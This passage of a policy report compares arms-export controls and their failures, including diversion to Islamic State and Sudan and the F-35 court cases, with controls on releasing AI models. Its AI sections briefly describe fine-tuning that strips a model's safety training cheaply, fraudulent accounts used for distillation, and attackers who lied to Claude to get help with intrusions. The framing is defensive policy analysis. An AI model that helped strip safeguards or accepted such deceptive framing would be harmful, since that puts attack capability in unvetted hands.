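An average lag can also hide a large gap on the most dangerous tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government test of Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, software that browsers use to run code. Kimi K3 never ran commands of its choice on the target, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. On a simulated company network, it completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers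 would have got less from them. But publishing the weights of one of those closed models that month would have added a good deal to the capabilities attackers could download.

A developer therefore has to make the comparison for each dangerous task. The same issue arose over the US export controls of June 2026, when critics claimed that weaker models could match the output reported from Claude Fable 5.

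### When a rival releases first

Some safety frameworks explicitly account for rivals' releases. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company lower its safeguards if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

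Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its measures would protect society effectively only if other developers adopted similar ones.

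OpenAI's conditions, particularly the duty to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, are better than an unconditional right to lower safeguards whenever competitors do. But they don't prevent a gradual decline. If one company sets its safeguards just above the weakest competitor's, another can do the same, and both companies' safeguards weaken when that competitor's do.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to stop training or deploying more capable models if it could not provide the required safeguards. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also thought no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends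 for the whole industry.

The obvious criticism is that Anthropic removed a promise just as keeping it might have begun to require a sacrifice. Anthropic's reasoning has some force, because if one company paused, its closed rivals could still sell a similar model within weeks. But the reasoning is weakest for a developer in the lead, since others cannot yet supply an equivalent model. A leader's release also gives competitors a reason to hurry, and may help them catch up if they can train on the model's outputs. Removing the promise also means that a company that might have paused if its rivals did the same now has to persuade them without having committed itself to anything.

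### Could developers report refusals to each other?

A system like the EU's for arms exports could let AI developers coordinate while still making their own decisions. A company that turns down or bans a dangerous customer could warn other providers, which would make it harder for the customer to move to a competitor. This is close to what EU governments do, though it would need privacy rules and a way for customers to challenge mistakes.

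A company could also report that it had withheld a model, or limited it to vetted users, because of a particular capability. Before releasing a model with a similar capability, another developer would have to ask what the first had found and explain its decision if it went ahead. "Essentially identical" would have to mean similar results on the same dangerous tasks, since the two models would have different designs. The EU's three-year period would be far too long, because open models may catch up within months. Three weeks for a reply seems workable, but silence should not count as agreement if the developer plans to publish the model's weights.

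The main difficulty is that AI developers compete with one another. The Council of the European Union requires EU governments to keep reported refusals confidential and not to use them for commercial advantage, and the reports go to officials, who don't sell arms themselves. But an AI company that reported a refusal would tell its rivals what its unreleased model can do and roughly when customers might get it. The report might also show them that a dangerous capability was achievable.

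Competition law is another obstacle to joint refusal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit certain agreements between companies that restrict competition. If several leading developers agreed not to sell a type of model, they would be limiting what customers could buy, and a safety motive would not automatically make that lawful. Even exchanging plans for future products can be legally risky, because it makes secret coordination easier. Letting each company make the final decision, as EU states do for arms exports, would reduce the legal risk but not remove it.

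Developers could lower the risk by reporting to a public body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, rather than to each other. The institute could compare the test results and tell the second developer only that another company had withheld a similar capability, and why. It would not pass on launch dates, prices or technical details. Cybersecurity offers a partial precedent. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. But that guidance concerned warnings about attacks. A scheme meant to influence which products reach the market would probably need clearer approval from the competition authorities, or an exemption in law.

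Such a scheme could start with a few American companies, but it would do little about open weights unless Chinese developers joined. Moonshot, for example, could still publish a model comparable to those the members had withheld. Members could at least use the months before then to warn defenders, provided they had agreed beforehand who would get early access and what those defenders needed to fix.

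## Diversion: how arms and models reach unauthorised users, and what conditions can prevent

An export licence names a buyer, and a vetted-access programme admits only users the developer has checked. Either control can fail if the arms or model later reach someone else. An interior ministry might keep 200 armoured vehicles at the border for twenty years, or a depot commander might sell thirty of them to a militia within the first year. Officials have to estimate the risk of diversion before they grant a licence, and they can attach conditions that reduce it.

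### Article 11 and the missing duty to refuse

The ATT does not define diversion, though its preamble refers to diversion to the illicit market, or for unauthorised end use and end users. *Preventing Diversion*, an article on the treaty's obligations, points out that one missing authorisation is enough to make a transfer diversion. If the ministry's own government approves handing the vehicles to a friendly militia but the exporting state does not, the handover is still diversion.

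Article 11 has no overriding-risk test, so it does not oblige an exporting state to refuse a transfer, however high the risk of diversion. It is also narrower than Article 7. Brian Wood, in a 2020 brief for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, notes that Article 11's measures cover the eight categories of arms but not ammunition or parts. Many states wanted to include ammunition because it is cheap, portable and easy to hide, but they could not get consensus.

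The separation can make a transfer look safer than it is. Suppose officials put the risk that the ministry itself will commit serious violations at 12%, as before. In a separate file, they estimate a 30% chance that some vehicles will reach the militia, and a 50% chance that the militia will commit atrocities with them if it gets them. The risk from diversion is therefore 15%. An official who reads only the Article 7 file sees a 12% risk, but if the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious violation is 1 − 0.88 × 0.85, or about 25%.

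The treaty does not require officials to split the risks this way. The wording of Article 7 covers any use of the arms for the listed harms, whoever the user is, so the militia's likely atrocities belong in that assessment too. Wood notes that states may carry out the two assessments together. A combined assessment could reverse the decision on the armoured vehicles. Under the balancing reading, officials approved them because an expected harm of 12 was below a benefit of 15. If the militia's violations would be as grave as the ministry's, the expected harm rises to 27.

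Even a combined assessment leaves a gap when the new user would cause none of the listed harms. If corrupt officers were likely to sell the vehicles to a mining company for its guards, the exporting state would have to consider the risk, but neither article would clearly oblige it to refuse. UN embargoes are stricter because they usually forbid indirect supply as well as direct sales.

### The controls, from order to revocation

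Officials first check whether the ministry, its broker and the shipping agent exist, and whether any of them has a record of illegal sales. The US State Department keeps a watch list of about 295,000 entities for this purpose. In the 2025 fiscal year it reviewed 173,514 name matches, according to *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*, a summary of the department's annual report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Wood warns that authorities sometimes mistake a customer for the final user when that customer intends to pass the goods on.

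The ministry also supplies an end-user certificate. Officials should confirm that it is genuine, but even a genuine certificate is only a promise and cannot replace an assessment of the whole case. Exporters often add a re-export limit, which either forbids the buyer from passing the goods on or requires the exporter's written consent first.

When the vehicles arrive, the exporter may ask for proof of delivery, though states do not always check that the goods reached the stated user. Inspections after shipment go further than proof of delivery. For certain sensitive items sold between governments, DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages these sales, requires inventories by serial number and security assessments of the buyer's storage sites.

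An exporter that discovers diversion can revoke the licence, but this stops only future deliveries. It can also withhold spare parts or refuse the next order. Under Article 11(4), a state that detects diversion must take "appropriate measures", such as warning other affected states and opening an investigation. Article 12 helps investigators by requiring states to keep export records for ten years. Project Ploughshares' *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* points out that discussions tend to focus on prevention, although the response after detection matters just as much.

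### What the Blue Lantern checks find

Blue Lantern is the State Department's programme for checking commercial arms exports. Before a shipment, officials confirm that the foreign parties are genuine and the order is legitimate. Afterwards they can check whether the buyer has kept to the conditions on use, transfer and security.

In the 2025 fiscal year the department began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavourable.

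| Region | Share of checks begun, 2025 | Unfavourable, 2024 | Unfavourable, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 37% | 41.4% | 22% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 37% | 36.2% | 23% |
| Western Hemisphere | 10% | 14.3% | 17% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7% | 40% | 10% |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 5% | 55.3% | 33% |
| South and Central Asia | 4% | 16.7% | 50% |

The 27% figure comes from checks that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes as targeted, with officials looking into suspicious applications and reports of misuse. It therefore doesn't show what share of all American arms exports buyers divert, and a random sample would probably produce a much lower rate. The regional figures also vary widely because some rest on few cases, such as the 16 or so checks begun in South and Central Asia in 2025.

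An unfavourable result also does not mean that the goods have gone missing. The most common cause was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, up from 32. In 29 cases officials found damaging information about a foreign party or considered the party unreliable, and in 20 they could not confirm the order or the receipt of the goods. In nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed, and in five they found insecure storage. These counts add up to more than the number of unfavourable cases, so some cases must have had more than one cause. A refusal to cooperate is still a good reason to stop a sale, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that the department denied or returned some applications and removed some parties from licences.

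Blue Lantern does not cover sales between governments, where the record is less reassuring. In February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents that might have broken the terms of such transfers, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. For most of the known incidents, it could not show that it had decided whether they met the legal criteria for reporting. As a result, GAO found, State had no readily available information on which partners had kept to their agreements, which could inform decisions on future sales.

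### European weapons in the hands of Islamic State

Conflict Armament Research, a London-based organisation, sends investigators to war zones to trace weapons. Between July 2014 and November 2017, its teams worked along the front lines against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. They recorded serial and lot numbers, then asked manufacturers and governments where the items had first gone. Its report *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) analyses more than 40,000 items.

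Bulgaria exported an anti-tank missile to the US Army on 12 December 2015 through an American company, Kiesler Police Supply. The army had certified that it would be the end user, and the file also contained a delivery certificate. No more than 59 days after the export, Iraqi police recovered the missile's launch tube from Islamic State in Ramadi. In December 2016 a Syrian rebel group published photographs of its fighters with a missile from the same lot and with a nearby serial number, which suggests that both missiles had passed through the same supply chain to Syria.

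The same thing happened with Romanian rockets. Romania delivered 9,252 of them to the US Army on 4 December 2014, under a certificate that barred re-export without Romania's consent. In July 2016 Islamic State released a video showing a crate from that lot, which it had captured from a rebel group armed and trained by the United States. In Iraq, investigators also found rockets from the same lot.

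The re-export limit failed. The buyer was genuine and received the goods, so neither an identity check nor a delivery certificate would have caught the problem. The United States then supplied the weapons to Syrian rebels without telling the governments that had sold them. Euronews reported that Bulgarian weapons sold to Saudi Arabia and later found with Islamic State had all been subject to similar limits. EU officials must consider whether a buyer has respected such limits in the past, but they cannot do so if the buyer hides its breaches and nobody traces the weapons.

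Conflict Armament Research could not establish exactly how Islamic State obtained each item. The group captured some in battle and probably got others from rebel groups that merged or changed sides, and the investigators could not rule out direct supply. Islamic State had also captured large stocks from the Iraqi and Syrian armies, and a re-export limit does not prevent such capture. An exporter worried about capture has to assess whether the buyer can defend its depots, or else sell it fewer weapons.

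### Bulgarian mortar rounds in Darfur

On 21 November 2024, Sudanese fighters allied with the army filmed crates of 81 mm mortar rounds from a convoy they had seized in the desert. They said the convoy was supplying the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the militia fighting the army. Gadeva and Peschard (2025), journalists at France 24, used the markings to trace the rounds to the Bulgarian manufacturer Dunarit. The export code on a crate began with BG, for Bulgaria. The numbers on the rounds began with 46, Dunarit's code, and ended with 19, for 2019.

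Bulgaria told UN investigators that it had shipped rounds with the same serial number to the military of the United Arab Emirates in 2019, according to Reuters' *UN panel investigates Emirati links to seized weapons in Darfur* (2025). It also told Reuters that nobody had asked permission to re-export them. The EU has had an arms embargo on Sudan since 1994.

The UAE denies arming the RSF and has said that the UN panel's latest annual report contained no substantiated evidence against it. But that report did not discuss where the rounds came from, and Emirati officials had declined to give investigators cargo manifests for 15 flights from the UAE to Chad, citing a tight deadline. The markings are strong evidence that the rounds left their authorised user, though they do not show who sent them on.

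The most avoidable failure here was the check on the intermediary. The rounds went through International Golden Group, an Emirati company that Gadeva and Peschard describe as known for moving weapons into embargoed zones. UN reports had linked it to illegal shipments to Libya since 2013, and one in 2016 concerned Bulgarian rifles. Bulgaria's export control commission replied that it had authorised a sale to the government of a country under no sanctions. That may be true, but it covers only the first buyer. Given this importer's record, officials had good reason to ask where the rounds would go next.

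The re-export limit also failed, and proof of delivery again did not prevent diversion. A delivery certificate from August 2020, more than four years before the seizure, named the UAE's armed forces as the purchaser. Inspections would have had to continue for years, and ammunition is hard to account for because a buyer can say its troops fired it in training. Since mortar rounds are ammunition, Article 11's specific measures did not cover them either, although Articles 6 and 7 and the EU criteria did.

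The discovery gave European politicians some leverage, but only after the rounds had reached Sudan. The broadcaster DW reported that members of the European Parliament were considering whether to demand a halt to trade talks with the UAE.

### How models reach unauthorised users

A leak of model weights resembles a theft from an arms depot, except that the owner keeps the original and may not notice. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a copy online for anyone to download (Vincent, 2023, *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, The Verge). Approved applicants already had copies, so nobody needed to break into Meta's computers.

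Sharing weights with vetted users is far riskier than letting them use a model on the developer's own machines. Suppose a hundred laboratories each hold a copy, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After one leak, the vetted release is in effect an open-weight release.

With API access, the more common problem is that unauthorised users obtain accounts. Resellers can buy access in a permitted country and sell it to customers the provider would reject, much as a front company orders arms for an undisclosed user. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It said resellers had helped them reach the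 model, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

Anthropic alleged that the purpose was distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities without copying its weights, and the new model may not inherit the original's safeguards. Closing the accounts stops the collection of outputs but does not remove what the new model has already learned. Anthropic competes with the three companies and relied on its own records, so its evidence is weaker than the serial numbers on the mortar rounds, which the exporting government matched.

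A user can also lie to the model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a legitimate security company. Anthropic had to detect them from their activity, and a check at sign-up might not have helped if they had used a real person's account.

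Removing the safeguards from published weights is a different kind of diversion, because the user was free to download the model but puts it to an unauthorised use. Qi and colleagues (2024), cited by Gomes, weakened a model's safety training for less than 20 cents. The UK's AI Security Institute found that users could remove safeguards within minutes. Qi and colleagues also succeeded with a closed model whose provider let customers fine-tune it, so keeping weights private is not enough if customers can retrain the model freely. The provider of a closed model can at least screen training requests or withdraw the service.

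The chips that run AI models are physical goods, and smugglers divert them much as they divert arms. Gomes notes that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips under false shipping papers.

### Why open weights have no end user to assess

An arms licence application names the end user so that the assessor can distinguish safe recipients from dangerous ones. The developer of an open-weight model cannot make this distinction, because anyone can be the end user. It would have to make a single release decision covering hospitals, schools, foreign armies and criminal gangs.

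In the earlier example of five million users, about five would attempt serious misuse. If an API provider could identify and turn away 80% of them, about one would remain. A developer that publishes the weights turns away none of them, and people it doesn't know can pass the model on to others.

The other arms controls fail for similar reasons: there is no delivery to confirm or depot to inspect, and copies can't be taken back. Licence terms that forbid certain uses are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice acknowledges how difficult it is to monitor misuse after a release. The code encourages developers of open models to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

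Practical obstacles exclude some people. A very large model may need more computing power than a lone criminal can afford, although smaller versions run on ordinary computers. Gomes proposes building controls into chips so that the hardware could verify what it runs and limit unapproved work, roughly like a re-export limit that enforces itself. But replacing the chips already in use would take years, and the proposal raises questions about privacy and who would approve the work.

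For now, a developer that wants to publish weights has to assume that the most dangerous plausible user will get them and remove as many safeguards as possible. OpenAI made much the same assumption when it retrained gpt-oss before release.

### Controls while the model stays with the developer

Developers that keep a model on their own computers have a counterpart to almost every arms control.

| Arms control | API or vetted access | Open weights |
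|---|---|---|
| Check on the buyer and intermediaries | Identity checks, applications, a search for resellers | None after publication |
| End-user certificate | Terms of use and a stated purpose | Licence terms that are hard to enforce |
| Re-export limit | Ban on resale and on copying the model | Licence terms that are hard to enforce |
| Delivery check | Secure login for the approved user | None |
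| Inspection after shipment | Monitoring and automatic filters | Reports from victims, police or researchers |
| Revocation | Account closure | No effect on copies already downloaded |

Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of false accounts, and they give investigators a name if someone misuses an account. But they reveal little about intent, since a criminal may have a valid passport and a security researcher may have good reasons not to hand one over.

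With vetted access, the developer also judges what users want the model for. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to highly capable models so that they can find and repair flaws in important software. OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity uses a widely available model that refuses more requests from ordinary accounts but helps security professionals who pass the company's checks with more sensitive work. Glasswing is closer to an individual export licence. OpenAI's programme can serve many more defenders, including small teams that a hand-picked list would miss, but the company has less time to examine each one.

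As with arms exports, both approaches carry the risk that the end user is not the party that signed the agreement. An approved company may have thousands of staff and contractors, so a developer needs to know which of them will use the model and how the company will remove their access when they leave. Governments may also decide who qualifies, as the United States did in June 2026 when it limited who could use Mythos 5.

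Vetted users can also divert the model's results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a count of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% were marked as fixed. Details of the rest would be valuable to an attacker without access to the model, so access controls have to cover the model's findings too. The figures also suggest that giving defenders a head start does limited good unless somebody pays for the repairs.

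AI developers have their clearest advantage over arms exporters in monitoring. The State Department began about 390 Blue Lantern checks in a year, whereas a provider can run a classifier, an automatic filter, on every request. The filter can block a request or pass it to a human reviewer. It can also connect requests that look harmless individually and come from different accounts.

Because serious misuse is rare, even a good classifier will mostly flag harmless requests. Suppose one request in a million is seriously harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of those but also flags one harmless request in a thousand. Among a billion requests, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and flag about a million harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. If the provider blocked every flagged request, many defenders would lose help they need, as Hugging Face's staff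 did when commercial models refused to analyse their attack records.

Vetting and monitoring work better together because knowing who a user is helps the provider judge a flagged request. A flagged request from a known hospital security team, working at its usual hours on its own network, probably needs only a quick look. The same request from a week-old account that shares payment details with fifty others deserves much more suspicion. The provider should still monitor approved users, since an attacker who steals a trusted account gains its privileges.

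Closing an account ends the user's access to the model, but the user may return under another name or move to another provider. Closure works best when the provider also looks for linked accounts and finds out which of its checks the user got past.

### Removing dangerous material before training

Someone who obtains a model's weights may be able to remove its refusals and filters. A developer can instead try to stop the model from learning a dangerous skill. The closest parallel in the arms trade is an export version of a weapon built without some of its capabilities, which stays less capable whoever ends up with it.

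Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so every copy has the reduced hacking ability.

The change roughly doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. That could matter in a long attack in which every step has to succeed. If an attack had five independent steps and the model failed each at these rates, its chance of completing the attack would fall from 61% (0.905⁵) to 35% (0.81⁵). Real attacks allow retries, so the practical effect is probably smaller.

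Even after the cut, the model scored far above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot made the new model less dangerous than it would otherwise have been, but still published one much better at hacking than the last. An assessment of marginal risk has to count the 48-point rise over the earlier model as well as the 9.5-point fall between the two versions of K3.1 Pro.

Cyberattack skills may be especially hard to remove because they overlap with ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a memory error has learned much of what an attacker needs. Removing training data might work better where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised, as in some areas of biology, though it could make the model less useful to legitimate researchers.

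Someone with the weights can also try to teach the model what Moonshot left out. This should take more data and skill than switching off a refusal. That would stop some casual users, but a well-funded group might still succeed. The most useful figure for a release decision would be the hacking score after a capable team had spent a realistic budget on retraining. If the score returned to about 90%, the only obstacle the removal had added would be the time and money needed for retraining.

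## How strategic and commercial interests decide cases, and who can review them

A government can assess an export carefully, find a clear risk and still approve it. In September 2024 British ministers found a clear risk that Israel might use British arms in serious violations of the laws of war in Gaza. They suspended about 30 licences, as their criteria required, but continued to allow exports of parts for the F-35, a fighter aircraft that Israel flies. The courts then had to decide how far they could review that exception.

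### Britain's exception for the F-35

Eight partner countries, led by the United States, build and maintain the F-35. Israel buys the aircraft but is not a partner. British companies make ejection seats, tail sections and many other parts, and are the only suppliers of many critical ones. The parts go to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, or to the Global Spares Pool, a stock shared by all the aircraft's operators. Once a part is in the pool, British officials usually can't tell which country will receive it.

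Officials began reviewing all licences for Israel on 9 October 2023, two days after the Hamas attack. According to the High Court judgment in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Males and Steyn, 2025), officials still thought in June 2024 that Israel was committed to complying with the laws of war. In July they decided it was not, mainly because of its treatment of detainees and the war's effects on civilians, including damage to water and sanitation. The foreign secretary told the business secretary, who decides on licences, that a finding of clear risk was "the only conclusion available to him".

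The defence secretary advised that Britain could not keep its parts out of Israeli aircraft without suspending supplies to the whole F-35 programme. He thought even a brief suspension would have a "profound impact on international peace and security", because NATO relies on the F-35 to deter Russia. He also thought it would damage American confidence in Britain.

On 2 September 2024 the business secretary suspended licences for items that Israel might use in Gaza but exempted the F-35 programme. The suspension still applied, in principle, to F-35 parts that officials could identify as going to Israel. To justify the exemption, he relied on a sentence in the 2021 statement that introduced the licensing criteria, which lets ministers adopt "specific measures" in specific cases if they announce them to Parliament. The criteria appear to rule out any licence where there is a clear risk, but that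 sentence allows exceptions without stating how broad they can be.

### How officials assessed incidents in Gaza

From October 2023 to the start of September 2024, officials looked at 413 incidents and found a possible breach of the laws of war in one, according to Al-Haq, the Palestinian human rights organisation that brought the case. That incident was the attack that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers. *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful* (Johnson, 2025) gives the same figures but describes the finding as a breach rather than a possible one.

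The *Skeleton Argument of the Secretary of State*, the Business and Trade Secretary's written case for the government, explains why the number was so low. Officials could seldom find out in time what a strike was aimed at or what military advantage the commander expected. They had no access to Gaza, and much of what they heard was disputed or deliberately false. In the last assessment before the decision, they analysed 13 of the most worrying incidents out of 65 reported allegations.

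Ministers gave more weight to Israel's treatment of detainees and its restrictions on aid, which were easier to establish, than to the count of one possible breach in 413 incidents. Taken alone, that count would suggest that Israel almost never broke the law. Ministers instead inferred from the detainee and aid findings that Israel's stated commitment to the law was unreliable in air strikes too, which was a sensible use of poor evidence. In the Yemen cases, by contrast, British officials had concluded from a small number of possible breaches that there was no clear risk.

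The method left ministers with little idea of how much unlawful harm to expect. Al-Haq wanted to challenge it, but another High Court judge ruled in January 2025 that this was unnecessary, because the case now concerned the exemption and ministers had already accepted there was a clear risk.

### What the British courts decided

Al-Haq began its claim in December 2023, before the suspension, and later rewrote it to challenge the exemption. The High Court rejected all the remaining arguments on 30 June 2025.

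| Al-Haq's argument | The High Court's answer |
|---|---|
| The exemption broke the ATT, the Geneva Conventions and the Genocide Convention | A British court could not decide this, because Parliament had not made the relevant duties part of domestic law |
| It broke unwritten rules of international law that British courts should apply | Such rules could not restrict the government's decisions on defence in this way |
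| It created a significant risk of helping others commit war crimes, which went beyond the minister's legal powers | The law gives the minister a power to suspend licences in such a case, not an absolute duty |
| Britain could have told the spares pool not to send British parts to Israel | The programme's rules require consensus, and the other partners would not realistically have agreed |
| Ministers examined the cost of suspension closely but not the severity of the harm in Gaza | This was rational, because a closer look at the harm would not have changed the result |
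| Ministers should have considered suspending every military licence for Israel more carefully | This went beyond the criteria and was a political choice |

The government argued that Article 6(3) of the treaty requires actual knowledge and that Article 7 calls for balancing. Al-Haq argued that constructive knowledge is enough under Article 6, and that Article 7 forbids an export that is more likely than not to contribute to serious violations. The judges set out both positions but did not decide between them.

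Al-Haq had a possible way around this obstacle. The British criteria include a commitment to respect the ATT, so a court checking whether the minister had followed his own criteria might have had to interpret the treaty. Males and Steyn replied that the minister had not claimed to follow the criteria, because he had made the exemption outside the policy.

The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 12 November 2025, largely for that reason. Dingemans (2025), in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, treated the minister's departure from the criteria as a finding of fact that Al-Haq could not overturn. A minister who misapplies a criterion is therefore easier to challenge in court than one who openly sets all the criteria aside. The minister must tell Parliament about the departure, which has some value, but MPs could not read the secret evidence about why Britain had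 no other option.

### A risk that nobody measured

The government said it had weighed the dangers of suspension against those in Gaza. In the symbols used earlier, a balancing test forbids an export if *p*(1 − *m*)*H* is greater than *B*. Here *B* is the damage to security that Britain avoided by continuing to supply the programme. Ministers had detailed advice about *B*, but all they knew about *p*(1 − *m*)*H* was that the risk was "clear" and the possible violations "serious".

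Very different cases could count as a clear risk of a serious violation. Suppose the benefit of exporting, *B*, is 100. A 10% chance of an isolated violation with a harm of 20 gives an expected harm of 2, so exports should continue. A 60% chance of widespread atrocities with a harm of 1,000 gives an expected harm of 600, so they should stop. Al-Haq made this argument without the numbers, and the government answered that neither extreme matched the evidence before the minister.

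Lady Justice Andrews, who first considered the application to appeal, thought that one consideration can sometimes outweigh another so heavily that nobody needs to measure the lesser one precisely. That is reasonable if someone has at least set an upper limit on the lesser one. But Males and Steyn accepted that even the secret evidence contained no further assessment of how likely or how grave the violations would be.

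Dingemans went further than Andrews and wrote that a minister could conclude that the need for F-35 parts "would always outweigh" the risk. CAAT's *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal regarding arms licences* (2025) objected that the government could name no upper limit to the crimes it would tolerate. The government had denied in its written case that nothing could ever outweigh the programme, but it didn't say what would, so an outsider cannot distinguish its position from the one it denied.

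The calculation should also count only the harm that British parts would add. Males and Steyn observed that the exemption had not created the danger to life in Gaza and that a suspension would not remove it. The government added that Israel did not depend on the F-35 to continue the war. Both points reduce the harm counted against the exports, but the government could not also argue that Israel would simply buy the same parts elsewhere, because it had told the court that losing British parts would disrupt F-35s across the programme within weeks, presumably including Israel's.

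Males and Steyn stressed that the issue before them was whether a court could order Britain to leave a defence programme that ministers considered vital, not whether Britain should arm Israel. They held that whether to leave was a question for a government answerable to Parliament. The judges ruled only that they could not decide whether the exemption was compatible with international law, and Al-Haq pointed out after the appeal that no court had found that it was.

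### The Dutch courts and the same aircraft

The Netherlands hosts a warehouse of F-35 parts, which it shipped to Israel and other countries under an open-ended 2016 licence. After the war in Gaza began, the Dutch trade minister reassessed the licence and left it in force. According to a government letter in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the minister had asked whether there were foreign policy or security reasons not to supply Israel.

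Oxfam Novib and two other organisations sued. They lost in the first court, but in February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague found a clear risk of serious violations and ordered the state to stop the exports within seven days. The minister removed Israel from the licence and appealed. The Government of the Netherlands' *State lodges appeal in cassation against judgment on distribution of F-35 parts* (2024) gave strategic reasons for the appeal much like Britain's. The government wanted to convince allies that the Netherlands was still a reliable partner, and it called the aircraft crucial for Israel's security.

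The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) held on 3 October 2025 that the minister has no duty to reassess a licence when circumstances change. If he chooses to reassess it, he must apply the mandatory criteria in the ATT and the EU's Common Position, and he must stop the exports if he finds a clear risk of serious violations. The court also held that the appeal judges were wrong to make that finding themselves. It gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence properly and said that a civil court could review the result.

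Unlike the British judges, the Dutch court could apply the treaty because the treaty's obligations are part of Dutch law. The Dutch government understood the ruling to mean that, in the reassessment, it could not consider the wider foreign policy interests that had decided the British case.

According to TRT World's *Netherlands keeps F-35 parts ban on Israel despite court ruling* (2025), the government said within hours that it would keep the ban. Its formal reassessment came after the Gaza ceasefire of 10 October. Ministers told parliament that one month was too short to judge whether the ceasefire would last, so they kept Israel off the licence and promised another reassessment within six months (Tweede Kamer (2025)). They refused to show parliament the reassessment, partly because it contained information that could harm relations with other countries.

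The Netherlands and Britain differ less in practice than in law, because both governments stopped the shipments to Israel they could identify and protected the F-35 programme. The Brussels Times' *Netherlands puts sale of F-35 parts to Israel on hold* reported that parts could still go from the Netherlands to other countries, which the trade minister called crucial for Dutch standing in the European defence industry. Some of those parts may end up in aircraft that the United States delivers to Israel. Males and Steyn had noted a few months earlier that the Dutch restrictions on such indirect exports seemed no stricter than Britain's.

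The ruling also gives ministers a reason to leave a licence alone when they suspect it has become dangerous, because they only have to apply the mandatory criteria if they reassess it. *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël*, a Dutch law article, notes that the case raises doubts about whether open-ended licences for multinational projects are lawful. Making licences expire every year would remove much of the problem, since the minister would have to apply the criteria at each renewal.

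### American policy since 2025

Ministers in Britain and the Netherlands had to explain why a strategic interest should outweigh a human rights criterion. The United States has moved towards a policy under which that conflict hardly arises. In April 2025 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's "more likely than not" policy with his own 2018 policy. *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry* (Abramson and Klare, 2026) explains that the 2018 policy gave more weight to business and much less to human rights than Biden's did.

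An executive order of 6 February 2026, the "America First Arms Transfer Strategy", went further. Its first priority for arms sales is to build up American production of the weapons that the country's security strategy requires. It favours buyers who have invested in their own defence or occupy important territory, and it directs officials to compile a sales catalogue and speed up deliveries. Abramson and Klare found no mention of human rights in it. The order does create a group to coordinate checks on how buyers handle American weapons, but the group's main task seems to be preventing diversion, not finding out whether the authorised buyer commits abuses.

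Under Article 7 of the ATT, which does not bind the United States, officials can count a contribution to peace and security as a benefit of an arms sale. A sale meant to keep a production line open has a different aim, and an order from an abusive government serves that aim as well as an order from a careful one. Strategic aims don't always favour dangerous buyers, though. In December 2025 the administration proposed eight arms packages for Taiwan, worth $11 billion in total, to help deter a Chinese invasion, and officials applying Article 7 might well have counted that as a contribution to peace.

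Congress has also lost some of its influence. By long custom, senior members of the two foreign affairs committees could place a hold on a proposed sale before the government formally notified Congress. In January 2026 the administration bypassed that step for $6 billion of arms for Israel, which it could do because no law required presidents to respect the custom.

### Do the criteria restrain exports or excuse them?

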